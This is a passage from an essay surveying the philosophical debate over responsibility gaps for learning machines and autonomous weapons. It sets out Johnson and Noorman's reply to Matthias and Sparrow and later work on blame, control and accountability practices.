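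### Johnson's charge of false assumptions

Johnson wrote her article in response to the work of the business ethicist Richard De George, who had claimed in 2003 that only people can be morally responsible for the results of computing. Matthias and Sparrow seem to offer counterexamples to this claim. Johnson replies that both arguments rest on false assumptions about technological development and responsibility.

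She thinks they treat development as a sequence in which each technical advance leads to the next by a logic of its own, ending in machines that are useful, fully autonomous and impossible to understand. Historians and sociologists of technology have rejected this picture. They argue that engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public push a technology in different directions, and that its design could have turned out differently. Johnson cites signs that artificial agents were already developing in more than one direction. A 2012 Department of Defense report suggested that military work would focus less on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. A group of robotics researchers wrote in 2011 that they no longer saw greater independence as the primary problem, and also wanted agents capable of joint activity with people.

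The assumption about responsibility is that a machine's nature determines who, if anyone, can be responsible for it. Johnson holds that people create accountability through their norms and expectations, and that a machine's nature is therefore relevant but never decisive. In the future, people might hold manufacturers accountable, or several parties according to their contributions, or no one. She concedes that the idea of a technology for which no human can be responsible is coherent, and that people might end up with such a technology. But she calls the idea misguided where it implies that the technology itself would rule out human responsibility.

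Johnson's description of the technological assumption doesn't fit Matthias or Sparrow well. She says that those who foresee a gap make claims only about future machines, but Matthias wrote that adaptive lifts were already in regular use and that machines which change their own rules were "in development or already in use". Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, so he cannot think they are inevitable in a sense that excludes choice. He predicts pressure to remove human supervision and attributes it to enemies, speed and competition between states, which are the kind of social causes that Johnson says her opponents overlook. She also worries that talk of a gap may make people comfortable with machines for which no one is responsible, but Sparrow meant his argument to have the opposite effect.

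Her objection works better against Matthias's statement that some recent ways of building machines "inevitably lead to a partial loss of the operator's control". That may be true of a machine once someone has chosen to build it that way, but they could have chosen another design. Johnson points out that engineers can also build agents that are transparent and well within human control, or agents in which people control some aspects of the behaviour and leave others free. The lift with the five-minute rule would be an example of the last kind.

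### How much Matthias had already accepted

Johnson's proposal would still hold if Matthias replied that simpler or more controllable machines will not do the job, which is why he thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines. She separates accepting an unpredictable machine from accepting that nobody answers for it, so a hospital could use the cancer-detection program and still appoint someone to answer for its false alarms. Matthias's choice between giving up learning machines and facing a gap leaves out the option of keeping the machines and changing the practices.

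Matthias leaves out the possibility of new practices or laws when he states his dilemma, but he closes by asking for a way to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation". He says that *traditional* concepts of responsibility cannot bridge it. Johnson and Noorman likewise say that conventional notions of responsibility are difficult to apply to people who act with complex technology, and they ask for new policies, laws and institutions. Matthias also agrees with them that people choose to take the risk, since his note on the cancer program attributes that choice to society as a whole. Johnson and Noorman would want to know who in particular made the choice, such as a health ministry, a hospital or a buyer.

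Matthias wants new practices to prevent the injustice of holding people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, while Johnson and Noorman want new practices to ensure that people remain responsible. A country could, for example, set up a public fund that compensated everyone harmed by a learning machine, without blaming anyone or asking anyone to explain what had happened. Matthias does not object to sharing the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance, so he might well regard the problem as solved. By Johnson and Noorman's standard, the country would have chosen to have a responsibility gap, even though it compensated the victims.

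## Since 2014: whether the reply succeeds and how the debate was left

Instead of setting up a compensation fund, the country could appoint an official to answer for every learning machine in public use. She would have to explain each accident and resign over the worst ones, so Johnson and Noorman could no longer say that the country had chosen a responsibility gap. But if a machine did something she could neither foresee nor prevent, she would not deserve blame just because a practice obliged her to explain it or the law made her pay for it.

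Sparrow anticipated this problem in 2007, when he wrote that holding the commanding officer responsible risks making people answer for machines they did not control. It is the most serious difficulty for Noorman and Johnson's reply, though it does not arise in every case. Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians is responsible for the deaths, and so is an operator who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. A case is hard when a weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Some cases look hard only because nobody has asked who tested the machine or trained its operators, and Johnson and Noorman's longer list of people helps with those. The objection concerns the cases that remain hard after someone has asked those questions.

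### Whether blame requires control

One response is to give up the control requirement. Johnson reports that Santoro and colleagues did so in 2008, pointing out that people already assign responsibility in many settings without asking who had control. Her example is strict liability. Asaro has examined others, including vicarious liability, under which an employer may have to pay for what an employee does. Nagenborg and colleagues, also in 2008, argued that engineers' profession makes them responsible for dangerous products, whether or not they can control those products.

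Strict liability counts against part of Matthias's argument, because he mostly treats legal liability and moral responsibility together, but it does not settle who deserves blame. The argument from professional responsibility establishes that engineers have a duty to test their product, warn its buyers and find out what went wrong. They deserve blame if they neglect that duty. But if an engineer has done everything her profession requires, the argument gives an injured person no reason to resent her.

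Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) that blame can be fair without control. They imagine a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car at that moment, but she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive, so they consider her a fair candidate for punishment. They think the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

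The example is persuasive, but it does not show that control is irrelevant, because the driver did control whether she drove. Johannes Himmelreich, whose work Oimann and Tollon discuss, reaches a similar conclusion without giving up the control requirement. He argues that a commander who cannot control the harm a weapon does can still control the risk of that harm. His argument fits Noorman and Johnson's reply better, since their reply depends on what people decide before the machine acts. It also suggests that, in his lift example, Matthias looked for control too late, when the executive was already waiting.

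However, a person who knowingly takes a risk deserves blame only if she should not have taken it. Suppose a hospital without a pathologist brings in Matthias's cancer-detection program, tests it thoroughly and warns patients about false alarms. If a false alarm then leaves a patient frightened for a month while she waits for a second opinion, the hospital owes her an explanation, but it may have done nothing wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann also allow that there may be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

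Noorman's approach does bear on blame, because what people should have foreseen depends partly on the practices around them. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Such programs were new at the time, and one writer, Friedman, questioned whether the programmer had been negligent. Noorman writes that people would not accept his excuse today. Similarly, people might excuse Matthias's lift company for the first half-hour wait, but not for the hundredth if it had never looked for a way to limit such waits.

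### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that someone of high military or political rank sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do in a war. They accept Sparrow's case against blaming the programmers, the machine or an officer who has not agreed to it. But they think consent changes the officer's position, because she knows that the robots will make their own decisions and accepts punishment for their crimes as part of holding high office. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and responsibility arguably passes to whoever forced her.

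Champagne and Tonkens compare a general who agrees in writing to take the blame for a robot's actions to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. They also expect the arrangement to affect whether armies use such weapons. A general who may go to prison for what a robot does will want to make sure it behaves properly, and if no one is willing to sign, the army should not deploy it. Johnson and Noorman called for a similar practice the following year.

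The general's signature makes her liable and gives her a strong duty of care, but it is less clear whether it also makes her blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens expect critics to say that this is good policy but lacks an ethical link between the general and the robot's act. They answer that responsibility need not depend on having caused the act. But consent transfers liability more easily than blame. A father who guarantees his son's loan must repay it if the son gambles the money away, even though the father did not gamble.

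The general has more to answer for than the father if she also ordered the robots into battle, as Champagne and Tonkens suggest she might. If the order was reckless, she would deserve blame for it even if she hadn't signed, though having signed, she cannot claim that she didn't know the risk. If the order was reasonable, she has agreed to be punished for an atrocity that was not her fault. She could tell the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers that she had accepted responsibility for the deaths, but perhaps not why the aircraft bombed them.

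### When a practice blames the wrong person

Many people who take the blame for a machine never agreed to do so. Madeleine Clare Elish calls them a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noorman summarises Elish's argument that the media and the public tend to blame an accident on the nearest human operator, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker. The operator may have had little or no control over the system, while the more senior people who made the important decisions escape attention.

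The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that Noorman also describes, shows how this could happen. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. She would have been easy to blame, but Leveson and Turner's analysis of the accidents found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

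Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its sensing system failed. The legal process treated the operator on board as the person in control because she could have intervened, and prosecutors charged her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state authorities also bear some responsibility. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

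The Uber case poses a difficulty for the view that a responsibility practice is enough. A practice was in place, and someone was held responsible under it. A critic who says that this was the wrong person, or that the search ended too soon, needs a standard from outside the practice. Elish's standard is control. Noorman seems to accept it, since she writes that responsibility in such cases goes to "the wrong people". She and Johnson therefore cannot discard the control requirement altogether. They need something like it to judge whether a negotiated arrangement is fair, especially when a test driver has far less say in the negotiations than a company or a state.

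### Four gaps and what could close them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is four connected problems. Matthias described the first, a culpability gap, in which nobody is a fair target of blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, public bodies cannot give citizens the explanation they owe them. Some US states, for example, used private contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why the systems had made mistakes. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a machine do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A soldier may know the law of war and still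 break it with a new weapon because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

This division helps explain why the reply only partly meets Matthias's argument. Johnson took the responsibility at issue to be accountability as Bovens defines it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the same definition for public accountability, which they distinguish from the culpability that concerned Matthias. If they are right, Johnson mainly answered a worry about explanation, while Matthias was worried about blame. Although they cite neither Johnson nor Noorman, they support Johnson on another point, since they hold that bureaucracies and corporations can produce responsibility gaps without any learning machine.

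New practices could probably help most with active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to the safety culture that aviation has developed over years, and Johnson and Noorman's advice to assign duties early in development has the same purpose. Public accountability also depends largely on human arrangements, because a state can refuse to buy a welfare system unless its officials can explain the system's decisions. The doctor's case is harder because even the designers of her diagnostic system may not know exactly how it tells a positive case from a negative one. The hospital could choose a more transparent system, but no rule will enable her to give reasons that nobody knows.

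Practices can narrow the culpability gap, but probably cannot close it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers and institutions to ensure that at least one person understands what the machine can and cannot do, and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Otherwise, managers who know how to prevent an accident may have no motive to do so, and drivers who have the motive may lack the skill. They warn against relying on liability law alone, because it misses risky behaviour that happens to cause no provable harm, and because a rich company can simply pay. They accept that, even with these measures, some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

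### Noorman's encyclopedia entry of 2023

Noorman returned to the subject in 2023, when she revised her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. She presents Matthias's gap in one sentence, among the difficulties that complex technology creates, and does not directly rebut it. She cites Sparrow's argument that nobody can punish a machine, which fits the principle she shares with Johnson that responsibility stays with human beings.

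The entry presents the reply's central ideas in a section on responsibility as a practice. There Noorman restates her view that people keep renegotiating how they hold one another responsible, and cites her article on military robots. She draws mainly on Nissenbaum, who observed in the 1990s that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for how well they worked. Elsewhere the entry reports Bryson's argument that both machines and ethical frameworks are human products, so people can choose what place machines have in society. Johnson had argued much the same in a 2014 article, but the entry cites neither that article nor her papers with Noorman.

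In her encyclopedia entry, Noorman concludes that there is "no clear consensus" on what moral agency and responsibility should mean in an increasingly digital society. Such entries are supposed to survey a debate, so this conclusion does not suggest that she has withdrawn her reply.

### Sparrow's later writing and the rules for weapons

In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) said he wrote *Killer Robots* partly because he saw a real danger that the development of military robots could blur responsibility for killing until no one could be held responsible for particular deaths.

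By 2016 Sparrow was objecting to autonomous weapons on different grounds, arguing that they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. If he is right, appointing a general to answer for the weapon would not make it acceptable. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to him, denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons in the respect or disrespect they convey. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow acknowledged that writers disagree about what it means for a weapon to choose its targets, but maintained that in some sense the weapon itself determines who should live or die.

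Sparrow had predicted in 2007 that military competition would push armies to remove human supervision, whereas Johnson held that people could take development in another direction. The official positions that Oimann described in 2022 give some support to both. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive had a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, in which a human had to keep control over target selection. Some thirty countries wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons in advance, but the United States, Russia and Israel considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, and talks under a UN weapons convention had not produced even an agreed definition. The South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, a weapon station that could in theory fire automatically, said that all its customers required an operator to enter a password first. This supports Johnson, since the same machine could work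 with or without a human in charge. But an army could quickly drop the password if an enemy's weapons reacted faster, which is the kind of pressure Sparrow had in mind.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because writers disagree, often without saying so, about what makes a person responsible. On one view, responsibility depends on facts about the person, such as how much she knew and controlled, and people should blame her only if those facts justify it. On the other, which they trace to a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson, people's practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. They found no one who holds the second view and also believes that the responsibility gap exists.

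Noorman is not among the seven writers they examine closely, but her emphasis on changing practices places her nearer to Strawson's side. They list Johnson among those who argue that machines leave the traditional conditions for responsibility intact. This description fits Johnson poorly, because she thinks that responsibility does not always require control and that shared norms determine who is accountable.

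One difficulty for the practice view is that young children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Its defenders usually reply that blame must also be fitting, meaning that there must be a reason for feeling it towards that particular target. Noorman and Johnson would need some such condition too. Oimann and Tollon cite a growing number of psychological studies in which people attribute moral responsibility to robots and other nonhuman agents. If practices alone determined who is responsible, a society that did this habitually could make its robots responsible, which Johnson and Noorman want to rule out.

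Oimann and Tollon also complain that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not rebutted their many critics, and urge these believers to restate their case. If Oimann and Tollon are right, Noorman and Johnson are among the critics who have not been answered. Others still make similar arguments. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, maintains that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from it. Matthias would still separate the decision from what the machine then does.
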